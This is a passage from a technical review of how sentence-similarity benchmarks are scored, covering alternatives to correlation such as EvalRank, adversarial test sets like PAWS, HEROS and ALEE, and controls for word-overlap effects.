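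In a second analysis, which is less affected by sample size, Reimers and colleagues re-ranked the 88 runs of 2012 under different measures. Replacing Pearson with Spearman moved a run by 6.6 places on average and by up to 21. Replacing it with nDCG over all pairs moved runs by 19.0 places on average, and with nDCG over the top few pairs by 29.4. Two random orderings of 88 runs would differ by 29.3 places on average, so a run's Pearson rank gave essentially no information about how well it picked out the most similar pairs. Some of this disagreement must be noise, because nDCG over the top few pairs depends on ten pairs at most.

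Reimers and colleagues proposed choosing the measure by what an application does with the scores. They still recommended Pearson where the value itself matters, but preferred nDCG over the top results where a user wants the closest matches, and F1 where the application only sorts pairs into classes.

### EvalRank

Wang, Kuo and Li (2022), in *Just Rank*, went further and replaced the correlation with a search task. They argue that most applications need similar sentences to be close together and dissimilar ones to be far apart, but don't need the dissimilar ones in the right order. Their test, *EvalRank*, has four steps:

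1. Take the top quarter of pairs by human rating from the STS Benchmark and from Abdalla and colleagues' relatedness data. Counting each pair in both directions, this gives 6,989 *positive pairs*.
2. Put every sentence in the two datasets into a background collection of 24,957 sentences.
3. For the first sentence of each positive pair, rank the whole collection by cosine similarity and note the position of its partner.
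4. Report the share of partners in first place (Hits@1) or in the top three (Hits@3), or the average of 1 divided by the position (mean reciprocal rank, MRR).

Wang and colleagues evaluated 67 sentence models, 38 of them based on word embeddings, and compared the rankings with the models' accuracy on eight classification tasks. The table shows the Spearman correlations, multiplied by 100, for three of the tasks. The EvalRank rows use Hits@1.

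| Evaluation | Purpose of a citation | Movie reviews (MR) | Movie reviews (SST2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS Benchmark, usual correlation | 33.0 | 46.0 | 40.4 |
| Relatedness data, usual correlation | −14.5 | −8.4 | −16.3 |
| EvalRank, STS Benchmark pairs only | 66.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| EvalRank, relatedness pairs only | 66.6 | 84.5 | 82.1 |
| EvalRank, both | 69.0 | 85.4 | 82.7 |

The same human ratings predict the classification results much better when the test uses only the most similar pairs and ranks them against a large background. This suggests that much of the problem lies in the scoring rather than the data.

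Wang and colleagues also found that corrections that spread vectors more evenly, such as whitening and removing the top directions, raised STS scores mainly on dissimilar pairs, those rated between 0 and 2. Whitening lifted averaged BERT vectors from 47.3 to 71.8 on the STS Benchmark but lowered their accuracy on SST2 from 85.2 to 80.2. When they compared vectors by distance instead of cosine, whitened BERT no longer beat plain BERT. SIF's removal step is a similar correction, so part of its large gain on STS may also come from ordering dissimilar pairs better.

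The study's weakest point is its choice of classification tasks. Each task classifies a single sentence, several by sentiment, and there is no obvious reason why a measure of similarity should predict whether a movie review is positive. Wang and colleagues left out two sentence-pair tasks as too similar to STS. When they included those tasks in a parallel experiment on word embeddings, EvalRank's advantage mostly disappeared. The ordinary word-similarity dataset MEN predicted results on SICK's entailment labels better than EvalRank did (71.3 against 62.8 at best).

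EvalRank also keeps some features of the STS data, because its positive pairs come from collections whose makers mostly selected pairs by shared words or word vectors. This may make the partners easier to find by comparing words. Averaged GloVe vectors reached an MRR of 61.0, slightly above one version of InferSent (60.7) and not far below Sentence-BERT (64.1) and SimCSE (69.5). Averaged BERT vectors scored 68.0, ahead of Sentence-BERT. Ranking therefore changes which models look good, but it does not on its own expose methods that ignore word order. To do that, the background would have to include sentences with the same words in a different order.

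### Machine translation and search

In *Why is sentence similarity benchmark not predictive of application-oriented task performance?* (2022), Abe, Yokoi and colleagues tested up to 23 models, from bags of words and averaged GloVe vectors to Sentence-BERT and SimCSE, on the STS Benchmark and two applications that compare texts. One application is scoring a machine translation against a human one, and the other is finding passages that answer a search query. They used Pearson correlation to score the models on the STS Benchmark.

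The models' ranking on STS had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with their ranking on search but only 0.40 with their ranking on translation. One Sentence-BERT model scored 0.86 on STS and 0.66 on translation, while BERTScore, which matches the words of two sentences by their BERT vectors, scored 0.55 and 0.76. The search correlation contradicts a general claim that STS scores are unrelated to performance in use. However, the models varied widely in quality, which makes a high rank correlation easier to reach, just as a wide spread of ratings does within a dataset.

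Abe and colleagues then split the STS Benchmark by gold score. The ranking of models on pairs rated above 3 agreed well with their ranking on translation, but on low-rated pairs the rankings barely agreed or were reversed. Translations of the same sentence are nearly always similar, so a translation measure has to make fine distinctions near the top of the scale. Longer sentences also widened the difference between STS and translation. When they selected translation pairs whose length distribution was further from that of the STS Benchmark, the two rankings agreed less.

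## Test sets on which word overlap misleads

Methods that count shared words fail on pairs whose word overlap doesn't match their similarity in meaning, such as the one about the man, the dog and the canoe. The STS data contain few such pairs, so researchers have built test sets that consist mostly of them. They change a sentence's meaning while keeping most of its words, then check whether a system detects the change. Current embedding models usually do, but they make more errors than their STS scores suggest.

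### Current embedding models on negation, role reversal and antonyms

Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, tested 17 embedding models on altered sentences in five steps:

1. Take an English text that has a translation in another language.
2. Convert an English sentence into a graph that records who does what to whom.
3. Change one thing in the graph. The options are to add a negation, swap the agent and the patient, replace a word with its antonym, or replace a word with a more general one ("penguin" with "bird").
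4. Generate a new English sentence, the *foil*, from the changed graph. Discard it if an entailment model judges that it still follows from the original.
5. Check whether the embedding model places the translation closer to the original than to the foil.

For example, the test compares a Romansh translation of "The doctor believes the treatment works" with the original and with the foil "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works." The original should be the closer match. Guessing would be right half the time.

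The table shows the percentage of correct choices, averaged over ALEE's three collections of translated text. The STS column gives mean Spearman correlations on nine standard English datasets. Frank and Afli (2025) measured these correlations in *PTEB* for four of the models.

| Model | STS | Negation | Role swap | Antonym | More general word | ALEE mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | | 87.4 | 88.1 | 86.8 | 89.2 | 87.9 |
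| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 84.9 | 84.3 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 78.5 | 80.1 |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 69.3 | 85.3 | 75.5 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 84.3 | 80.3 | 72.4 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 81.4 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 68.2 | 69.8 | 69.1 |

Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranks the foil higher in one case out of five, despite a prompt to represent every detail of the text. The three Qwen3 models are within 3.5 points of each other on STS but 11 points apart on ALEE. EmbeddingGemma trails the largest Qwen3 model by almost 16 points on STS but by only 1.4 on ALEE. LaBSE, an older model with fewer than 600 million parameters, beats all of them on ALEE, probably because its developers trained it to match sentences with their translations and included hard negatives.

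Part of the error rate comes from the languages, since the three collections cover 61, 200 and 275 of them, many with little text online. Models' scores rose with the amount of text in each language in a common pretraining corpus, with a Spearman correlation of 0.77 on one collection and 0.73 on another. A model may fail on a Romansh pair simply because it was trained on little Romansh text.

In the collection with 275 languages, scores were also 16 percent lower on paragraphs than on single sentences. Each paragraph foil changes only one sentence, and a single vector for a long text represents one altered detail less fully.

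The translation is in another language, so it usually shares few words with either English sentence. ALEE therefore removes word overlap as a clue but doesn't make it misleading.

### English foils against English paraphrases

In English-only tests, overlap can point to the wrong answer. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, developed the graph method that ALEE extends. They asked whether a model places a sentence closer to a paraphrase of it than to a foil. One of their examples shows the difficulty:

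| | Sentence | Word overlap with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it. | |
| Paraphrase | You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it. | 4/√(10 × 9) = 0.42 |
| Foil | But you don't need to get somebody like Warren to do it. | 10/√(10 × 11) = 0.95 |

The team used some paraphrases from PAWS, a collection of high-overlap pairs described below, and others written by ChatGPT. The PAWS paraphrases share on average 90 percent of their distinct words with the original, and the ChatGPT paraphrases share 40 percent. The test covered 29 models, including komninos, which averages fixed word embeddings. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for six of the models.

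| Model | PAWS paraphrases | ChatGPT paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 95.5 | 82.0 |
| ember-v1 | 96.0 | 76.0 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 91.3 | 70.5 |
| LaBSE | 97.3 | 55.3 |
| SGPT-125M | 76.6 | 38.9 |
| komninos (averaged word embeddings) | 91.4 | 32.6 |

The averaged-embedding baseline came last on the ChatGPT paraphrases, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Five of the 28 other models also scored below 50 percent. On the PAWS paraphrases, however, the baseline was right 91 percent of the time and matched all-mpnet-base-v2, a popular sentence encoder, even though PAWS is adversarial. Its paraphrases keep almost all the original words, while a foil generated from a graph probably loses more of them, so the right answer tends to have more word overlap.

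Li and colleagues found that antonyms misled the models most often (31 percent of cases), followed by negation (29 percent), role swaps (21 percent), deleting part of the sentence (10 percent) and using a more general word (9 percent). But in ALEE, negation was the easiest change for most models to detect. The two tests used different models and different filters for foils. Li and colleagues kept only foils that an entailment model labelled a contradiction with more than 90 percent confidence.

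The choice of comparison sentence probably matters too. In the English test, a negated sentence differs from the original by one word, while the paraphrase may differ by six, so the model has to weight that one word more heavily than the six. In ALEE, the model only has to pick which of two similar English sentences better fits the translation.

The ranking of the 29 models also agreed only moderately with their ranking on MTEB, a general benchmark (Spearman correlation 0.54). The top model on MTEB, cde-small-v1, came 19th, and sentence-t5-large, which came first, was 16th on MTEB.

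*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) tests negation through search, using NevIR, in which each item has two contrasting queries and one relevant document for each query. A model gets credit only if it ranks the two documents correctly for both queries, so guessing scores 25 percent. A model that ignores the difference between the queries ranks the documents the same way twice and scores 0.

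Shuffling a sentence's words tests sensitivity to word order more directly. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) reports the cosine between averaged vectors before and after shuffling. When blocks of eight words were shuffled as units, the cosine was 0.906 for the language model T5 and 0.890 for BERT. When every word was shuffled separately, it fell to 0.729 for T5 and 0.724 for BERT. Averages of T5's fixed token vectors, which don't depend on context, stayed near 0.90 throughout. The averaged contextual vectors therefore depend on word order, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret without the cosine for two unrelated sentences, which is often high for averaged BERT vectors.

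### PAWS: the same words in a different order

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, built 108,463 pairs with high word overlap, some of them paraphrases and others not. They start from three phrases:

- "Flights from New York to Florida"
- "Flights to Florida from NYC"
- "Flights from Florida to New York"

The word-overlap baseline gives the first two phrases, which mean the same thing, a score of 4/√(6 × 5) = 0.73. It gives the first and third, which describe opposite journeys, the maximum score of 1.

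To produce many pairs of this kind, Zhang and colleagues swapped words within sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer website, and from Wikipedia:

1. Tag every word or phrase in a sentence with its type, such as adjective, person or place.
2. Treat the sequence of tags as a template, and refill each slot with a word of the right type from the same sentence. "Can a bad person become good?" can turn into "Can a good person become bad?"
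3. Use a language model to find the most natural new sentence, and keep it only if it is nearly as probable as the original. About 3 percent of candidates survive this step.
4. Have people accept, correct or reject each new sentence without seeing its source. About 88 percent passed.
5. Have five people judge whether the two sentences are paraphrases, and keep only pairs on which at least four agree.

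Swapping mostly produces non-paraphrases (67 percent on Quora and 88 percent on Wikipedia). To balance the Wikipedia data, sentences were machine-translated into German and back, which mostly produces paraphrases. Only results with a bag-of-words cosine of at least 0.9 with the original were kept, and at least half of these also had to change the word order.

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on ordinary Quora question pairs and tested them on similar pairs and on PAWS. They then added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data. The lexical baseline was a bag-of-words model that classified two sentences as paraphrases if the cosine of their vectors exceeded 0.5. The table shows accuracy in percent.

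| Model | Ordinary Quora pairs | PAWS, trained on Quora only | PAWS, after adding PAWS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| Decomposable attention | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

All six models scored about equally badly on PAWS at first. Only 31 percent of the pairs in the Quora part of PAWS are paraphrases, so a model that answered "paraphrase" every time would score about 31 percent. Most of the first-round scores are close to this, which suggests that the models labeled pairs with high word overlap as paraphrases. BERT can represent word order, but its training pairs had done little to teach it to use that information.

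The share of paraphrases also makes the last column harder to interpret. A model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score about 69 percent, more than ESIM and decomposable attention did after the extra training. Both had become better at ranking paraphrases above non-paraphrases, but only DIIN and BERT clearly solved the task.

The Wikipedia part gives a clearer result because 44 percent of its pairs are paraphrases. After training on PAWS, the bag-of-words model scored 55.8 percent, the same as always answering "not a paraphrase". The model also used two-word sequences, so some information about local word order was not enough. Decomposable attention, which matches words between the sentences without modelling their order, scored 57.1 percent. With word vectors from a BiLSTM, which processes the words in sequence, it scored 68.6 percent, while BERT scored 90.4 percent.

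### HEROS: one word changed

Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, changed single words instead of the order. They took 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments and altered each in six ways, which makes 6,000 pairs. They chose synonyms and antonyms by hand so that each replacement fits its sentence, which took 72 hours. One set of six looks like this, with the word-overlap score added:

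| Change | Sentence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | And that is why it is (or was) illegal. | |
| Synonym | And that is why it is (or was) illegitimate. | 0.88 |
| Antonym | And that is why it is (or was) legal. | 0.88 |
| Random word from BERT | And that is why it is (or was) here. | 0.88 |
| Typo | And that is why it is (or was) illiegal. | 0.88 |
| Negated main verb | And that is not why it is (or was) illegal. | 0.94 |
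| Negated key word | And that is why it is (or was) not illegal. | 0.94 |

Word overlap gives the same score whether a word in a sentence is replaced with a synonym, an antonym, a random word or a typo. It gives both negated versions of the sentence a higher score, because adding a word lowers the score less than replacing one.

HEROS has no gold scores, because Chiang and colleagues argue that how similar two sentences are depends on the use. A sentence and its negation are not paraphrases, but someone searching for a topic may want to find both. They therefore compared each encoder's average similarity across the six kinds of change, after adjusting for the average similarity of 250,000 random pairs.

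Averaged GloVe vectors hardly reacted to negation. They rated a sentence and its negation much more similar than two sentences that differ by a synonym, the same ordering that word overlap gives. The other 59 encoders were all transformers, and their behaviour depended mainly on their training data:

- **Question-answer pairs.** Encoders trained only on these were insensitive to negation. An answer and its negation both respond to the same question, so training gives little reason to separate them.
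- **Paraphrase and entailment pairs.** All but one of the encoders trained on paraphrase collections, which included entailment data, rated negations and antonyms as clearly less similar. The exception was a very small model.
- **All available pairs.** Encoders trained on 1.17 billion pairs from 32 datasets were again insensitive to negation. Entailment data made up only 0.24 percent of the total.
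- **No labelled pairs.** Unsupervised encoders were mostly insensitive to negation, and further training on entailment pairs made them sensitive.

Standard STS scores did not show these differences. A large RoBERTa model trained on all pairs averaged 81.07 on the STS tests, and a smaller one trained on paraphrases averaged 81.12, but only the large model rated negated sentences as very similar to the originals.

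### Conditional STS: one pair, several correct scores

In Conditional STS, a task introduced in 2023, systems rate how similar two sentences are in a stated respect, so the same pair can have different correct scores.

In an example from the rating scale, "The woman is playing the violin" and "The young lady enjoys listening to the guitar" are fairly similar if the condition is the kind of instrument, since both instruments have strings, but less similar if the condition is what the woman is doing. Their word overlap is 0.17 under both conditions.

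A method that ignores the condition can therefore reach a Pearson correlation of at most $\sqrt{B}$, where $B$ is the share of the variation in ratings that lies between sentence pairs rather than between conditions for the same pair. If half of the variation comes from the conditions, the limit is 0.71. Adding the condition's words to both sentences would not help the word-overlap baseline, because the overlap would rise by an amount that depends on the number of words in the condition, not on their meaning.

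### Relatedness data, where overlap stays informative

The test sets above were designed to make word overlap useless or misleading, whereas STR-2022, the relatedness data of Abdalla and colleagues, was meant to cover the whole range from unrelated to closely related. Its judges compared sentence pairs instead of scoring each one on a fixed six-level scale, which yields finer distinctions. Word overlap still reached the correlation of 57 reported earlier, so finer human judgments alone don't make a lexical method fail. That figure is not an unbiased estimate for ordinary text, though, because most of the pairs were selected by lexical rules.

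Scoring relatedness is also a different task for a lexical method than identifying paraphrases in PAWS. Two sentences that describe the same journey in opposite directions are not paraphrases, but a judge could reasonably call them closely related because both are about flights between the same places. The SemEval-2024 relatedness task, which used the SemRel2024 data, applied this broader notion to other languages, including several African and Asian ones.

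In PAWS, Zhang and colleagues report that about 1,000 of the 400,000 question pairs in the Quora collection consist of the same words in a different order, and that 80 percent of these are paraphrases. They had to generate non-paraphrases with the same words because the natural data contained so few.

### Low average overlap and a lexical advantage

Chiang and colleagues criticise standard STS data because the paired sentences often share few words, while other researchers criticise it for rewarding methods that count shared words. Both criticisms can be true, because even when pairs often share few words, the number they share can still correlate with human similarity ratings.

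Chiang and colleagues measured overlap with ROUGE-1, which compares the number of shared words with the lengths of the two sentences. The average was 55.8 on the STS Benchmark, 61.2 on SICK and 92.9 on HEROS. The correlation between overlap and ratings depends on whether pairs with higher overlap also have higher ratings, not on the average overlap.

The six official examples of the rating scale have an average word overlap of only 0.51, yet overlap has a correlation of 0.52 with their gold scores. On HEROS, by contrast, overlap is consistently high and varies little, so it provides almost no information.

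The same STS data contain few pairs that differ in one decisive detail, and a few such pairs hardly affect a correlation. Suppose a system scores every ordinary pair perfectly, with ratings spread evenly over the six levels. It also gives the top score of 5 to every reversed pair, such as "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", which people rate 1. Its Pearson correlation depends on how many reversed pairs the test contains:

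| Share of reversed pairs | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 percent | 0.97 |
| 5 percent | 0.87 |
| 20 percent | 0.58 |

In the Quora collection, about 200 of 400,000 pairs have the same words in a different order and a different meaning, so a system could get all of them wrong without visibly changing its score. The STS organisers chose their pairs differently, so the share may be higher there, but their selection rules did not specifically target reversed pairs. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius also note that most tasks do not usually rely on word order.

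### Are adversarial pairs a fair test?

One objection to these test sets is that nobody would write such sentences. The objection is least serious for PAWS, because people corrected or rejected its swapped sentences, and raters agreed with the majority on more than 95 percent of the final judgments. In *Sentence Smith*, two annotators judged 34 to 45 percent of the foils less fluent than the original, although almost all had a different meaning, as intended.

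ALEE's role swaps can produce nonsense. One sentence about tidal forces between a galaxy and the Milky Way became a foil in which a tide looks at effects and a team forces dark matter to darken. Michail and colleagues accept such cases as valid tests because the meaning did change. But a model might reject a foil because it is strange, or because other words also changed, without capturing who did what. A good score on these role swaps is therefore weaker evidence that a model captures sentence meaning than a good score on PAWS.

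High-overlap reversals and low-overlap paraphrases differ both in whether they preserve meaning and in how many words they change. People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by adding or replacing one word, such as by changing "withhold" to "administer" in an instruction about a drug, but they usually paraphrase by replacing many words. A test that compares natural reversals with natural paraphrases therefore cannot distinguish insensitivity to meaning from sensitivity to wording.

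Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured this effect by writing four variants of each original sentence. Two kept its decision and two reversed it. In each group, one variant shared many words with the original and the other shared few. Scores are AUROC values, here the probability that a pair with the same meaning gets a higher similarity than a pair with opposite meanings. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the model always ranks the pair with opposite meanings higher.

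| Comparison | AUROC across nine encoder set-ups and two tasks |
|---|---|
| High-overlap reversals against low-overlap agreements | 0 in 13 of 18 cases, at most 0.04 in the rest |
| Reversals against agreements, with overlap held equal | 0.44 to 0.82 |
| Many shared words against few, with meaning held equal | 0.98 to 1.00 |

With the natural design, every encoder's scores seemed to run opposite to similarity in meaning. With word overlap held equal, the weaker encoders were near chance, while the two strongest, bge and mxbai, separated one-word reversals from paraphrases with scores between 0.79 and 0.90. So the best encoders represent the reversal, but wording affects their similarity scores much more. The individual scores are rough because each cell has only 10 pairs, all generated by one model and labelled by one annotator, but the gap between the two designs is too large to be explained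 by these limitations.

In the results of Li and colleagues, many models did badly when the correct paraphrase shared 40 percent of its words with the original, and well when it shared 90 percent. The models' scores on the ChatGPT paraphrases therefore show whether a model gives more weight to meaning or to wording when the two conflict, but not whether it can detect a negation at all. Someone who searches a collection that contains a sentence, its paraphrase and its negation will face this conflict.

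A test set made only of high-overlap pairs cannot show whether a model recognises a paraphrase in different words. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) seeks paraphrases that share as few words as possible. A word-counting method fails on these by scoring them too low, and on PAWS by scoring the non-paraphrases too high.

Human judgments of such pairs are also less reliable than they look. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that people asked how similar two sentences are tend to rate pairs with many shared words as similar even when the meanings differ. The paper's own raters judged whether adversarial changes preserved the original meaning. PAWS raters answered a yes-or-no question about paraphrase, with high agreement. The STS scale lies between questions about similarity and questions about meaning, since raters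 choose a degree of similarity but each degree is tied to a description of meaning. If STS raters share some of this bias, the gold scores slightly favour overlap.

High word overlap also makes choosing between two sentences somewhat harder for people. In *FrameBench* (2026), a language-understanding test for language models, people scored 2.57 points lower on sentence pairs designed to look alike than on other pairs, and every language model also scored lower on the similar-looking pairs. A small drop on adversarial pairs therefore doesn't indicate a special defect in a model, but BERT's drop of more than 50 points on PAWS is much larger.

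A further objection is that adversarial pairs measure a different skill from STS. The moderate agreement between the rankings of Li and colleagues and those of MTEB supports this, as do the HEROS encoders that have equal STS scores but treat negation differently. However, a different skill can still be part of understanding a sentence. Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2025), in *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, note that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" necessarily understands "Mary loves John". Any system meant to represent sentence meaning must be able to tell the two apart.

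Training on PAWS pairs raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS from 33.5 to 85.0 percent, while its accuracy on ordinary Quora questions stayed at 90.5 percent. Some of what the models learned carried over to new text. DIIN trained on Quora questions alone scored 46.0 on the Wikipedia part of PAWS, measured by the area under its precision-recall curve. Adding PAWS pairs from Quora raised this to 70.5, and adding pairs from Wikipedia raised it to 92.9. About half of the improvement therefore came from a general sensitivity to word order, and the rest required examples from the same kind of text.

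## How an evaluation can guard against lexical solutions

Diagnostic test sets such as HEROS and PAWS each test one or two weaknesses, and most researchers will still report a correlation on ordinary STS data. Several procedures make that correlation easier to interpret, and most take little extra work because they reuse the same sentence pairs and ratings.

### Strong baselines with fixed settings

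Researchers who compare an encoder only with raw word overlap or plain GloVe averages overstate what it has learned. In Aldarmaki and Diab's tests, SIF weighting raised the score of random word vectors from 55.8 to 66.6 on the STS Benchmark. An encoder that scores 75 would lead the unweighted baseline by 19 points and the weighted one by 8, and neither baseline uses information about what words mean.

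Three baselines cover most lexical solutions:

1. **Raw word overlap**, as the STS organisers computed it.
2. **Frequency-weighted overlap**, which gives each word the SIF weight $g(w) = a/(a+p(w))$ instead of a 1.
3. **SIF** with a named, public set of word vectors.

The formula for the second is

$$\text{overlap}_g(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{w \in A \cap B} g(w)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{w \in A} g(w)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{w \in B} g(w)^2}}$$

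Evaluators should choose the baselines' settings before they look at the test scores. These settings include the tokeniser, the treatment of capitals and stop words, the source of the word frequencies, SIF's parameter $a$, and the sentences used to estimate SIF's common direction. The similarity measure matters too. In 2019, Zhelezniak and colleagues found that averaged word vectors compared by rank correlation rivalled the strongest deep encoders compared by cosine.

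The exact overlap formula matters less. Abdalla and colleagues used the Dice coefficient, the number of shared words divided by the average number of words per sentence. Others use the Jaccard coefficient $J$, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two sentences combined. Dice equals $2J/(1+J)$, so both rank all pairs identically and have the same Spearman correlation with the ratings.

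These baselines take minutes to run. A baseline is too strong if researchers choose the best of many settings on the test set, and usually too weak if they leave all settings at their defaults. Word vectors trained on paraphrases belong in a separate row of the results table, because they make the baseline a trained model.

### What a model adds beyond overlap

A *partial correlation* measures how well a model's scores follow the human ratings (the gold scores) once word overlap is held constant. It is calculated from three ordinary correlations: model with gold scores ($r_{mg}$), overlap with gold scores ($r_{og}$) and model with overlap ($r_{mo}$).

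$$r_{mg \cdot o} = \frac{r_{mg} - r_{mo}\,r_{og}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{mo}^2)(1-r_{og}^2)}}$$

For example, take the invented values $r_{mg}$ = 0.86, $r_{og}$ = 0.59 and $r_{mo}$ = 0.70. The numerator is 0.86 − 0.70 × 0.59 = 0.447, the denominator is 0.577, and the partial correlation is 0.78. Overlap alone accounts for 35 percent of the variation in the ratings (0.59²). Overlap and the model together account for 74 percent, the same as the model alone.

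The same calculation can be done with real data. Chen and Jacucci (2026), in *Lexical Coupling in GUI Element Grounding*, scored five encoders on the 2,879 development and test pairs of the STS Benchmark and published each encoder's Spearman correlation with Jaccard overlap. Jaccard overlap had a correlation of 0.651 with the ratings. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's results.

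| Encoder | With ratings | With overlap | With ratings, overlap held constant | With overlap, ratings held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.886 | 0.749 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| E5-large | 0.886 | 0.733 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| MPNet | 0.859 | 0.647 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| MiniLM | 0.845 | 0.687 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.814 | 0.608 | 0.69 | 0.18 |

All five encoders still correlate highly with the ratings, so overlap explains only a small part of their success. Their ranking also stays the same.

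The last column measures how much more closely an encoder's scores follow word overlap than the human ratings do. Noise in the ratings alone produces a small positive value. If noise limits a perfect system to a correlation of 0.97, an encoder as accurate as those in the table would get about 0.1 even if its errors had nothing to do with overlap. BGE-large and E5-large, the most accurate encoders in the table, score far above that, and their errors depend most on shared words.

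*On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) measures lexical similarity by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sentence into the other. Similarity scores from averaged BERT vectors correlated with edit distance much more strongly than human ratings did. Spreading the vectors more evenly weakened this correlation and brought the scores closer to the human ratings.

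Partial correlation assumes roughly linear relationships and controls for only one measure of overlap at a time. A high value also doesn't show that a model uses word order, since recognising synonyms is enough to raise it.

Reporting scores within *overlap bands* avoids the straight-line assumption:

1. Compute the word overlap of every test pair.
2. Sort the pairs by overlap and cut them into five groups of equal size.
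3. Within each group, correlate the model's scores with the ratings, and do the same for the SIF baseline.
4. Publish the number of pairs and the spread of the ratings in each group.

Raw overlap hardly varies within a band, so SIF is the more useful comparison there. Correlations within bands are less precise because each is computed on fewer pairs. The STS Benchmark's test set gives about 276 pairs per band, and a correlation of 0.80 on that many pairs has a margin of error of about 0.04. Correlations within bands may also be lower simply because the ratings vary less, so a drop means little without the baseline's score for comparison.

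Benchmark makers can publish word-overlap statistics. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports them for a test of whether language models act on an earlier remark without a reminder. In three of its categories, more than 94 percent of the remarks shared no content word with the later message that should make the model recall them. In a fourth, 95 percent shared at least one, and models did unusually well.

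For data without ratings, a triplet test can replace the correlation. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) counts how often a model places a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to a distractor with many of the same words. Shared words still misled both pretrained and instruction-tuned models. Forming the sentence vector by averaging over all tokens generally did better than using the last token, so a report should state which method it used.

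### An audit of interface matching

Chen and Jacucci's main study applies several of these checks to a different task, in which a software agent receives an instruction such as "tap Settings" and must find the right element on a screen. Researchers often score candidates by the similarity between the embeddings of the instruction and the element's text, and take a high similarity as evidence that the model understood the instruction. Chen and Jacucci asked how much of the model's success comes from matching words in the instruction to words on the label.

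One evaluation used three collections of recorded tasks on phones and websites. For each step, five encoders and two lexical methods, Jaccard and BM25, ranked all the elements on the screen. BM25 is a standard search formula that counts shared words, gives rare ones more weight and adjusts for length. On 32,646 Android steps with readable labels, BM25 put the right element first 55.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.0 percent for the best encoder, BGE-large, and 2.2 percent expected from random ranking.

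They then split all the Android steps by the kind of label on the target. The table shows the percentage of targets ranked first.

| Text attached to the target | Steps | BM25 | Best encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text | 21,539 | 62.4 | 56.3 |
| Visible text and a description | 2,668 | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| Description only | 8,441 | 39.6 | 40.7 |
| Internal identifier only | 9,669 | 6.4 | 12.4 |
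| Generic filler text | 2,629 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| None | 13,132 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

A single average would hide that word matching already works in the first three rows, while no text-based method works in the last three.

Their residual test uses logistic regression to predict whether an encoder ranks the target first. Its only inputs are the target's rank under BM25 and Jaccard, the number of candidates and the type of label, so it never uses the encoder's own scores. The regression's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. On the Android steps, the AUC was between 0.83 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance.

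If a model succeeds on the same instructions as a word-overlap baseline, that is weak evidence that the model matches words. An instruction that names its target clearly is easy both for a method that compares words and for one that compares meanings, so the two would tend to succeed on the same instructions even if the model compared meanings.

In a more direct test, called masking, Chen and Jacucci deleted the label of the correct element and left everything else unchanged. The share of targets ranked first fell by 22 to 38 percentage points, depending on the method. Further training on the task raised a small encoder's share from 51.8 to 69.4 percent, but deleting the labels reduced it to 15.1 percent. Deleting a label removes both its words and its meaning, so this test can't separate their effects either.

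The encoders put the right element first in 14 to 16 percent of the steps that BM25 got wrong. Always picking the better of BM25 and BGE-large would raise the success rate by 7 points, but this requires knowing the answer. A standard method of merging the two rankings, which doesn't require the answer, raised it by only 1.2 points, so a report should give both gains.

Chen and Jacucci warn against treating word overlap as cheating. People name a button by the word written on it, so matching that word is often the right way to find it. They ask instead whether an encoder's scores contain evidence beyond the shared words. The same five encoders beat Jaccard by 16 to 24 points on the STS Benchmark, so their failure to beat word matching on screens is due more to the task than to the encoders.

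### Independent selection and unfiltered ratings

Choosing sentence pairs by word overlap or by an encoder's scores affects the results of every method that resembles the selector. It is safer to choose pairs using information that no tested system computes, such as whether two captions describe the same photograph, two reports cover the same event, or two sentences translate the same original. Benchmark makers then add pairs from different photographs or events, plus a few hundred random pairs as a check.

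Organisers should also publish every candidate they rated, including those they later dropped, and the probability with which they sampled each pair. The effect of the 2015 filter on word overlap is visible only because that year's organisers also scored the systems on the unfiltered ratings. If the sampling probabilities are known, weighting each pair by 1 divided by its probability gives an estimate of the correlation in the whole pool of candidates. The estimate is unstable if a few pairs have very large weights, and it can't account for pairs that had no chance of selection.

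Pairing independently chosen sentences takes the most work of these procedures, because many of the pairs turn out to be unrelated. The pairing rule can also narrow the range of topics, as when Abdalla and colleagues paired tweets about the same target.

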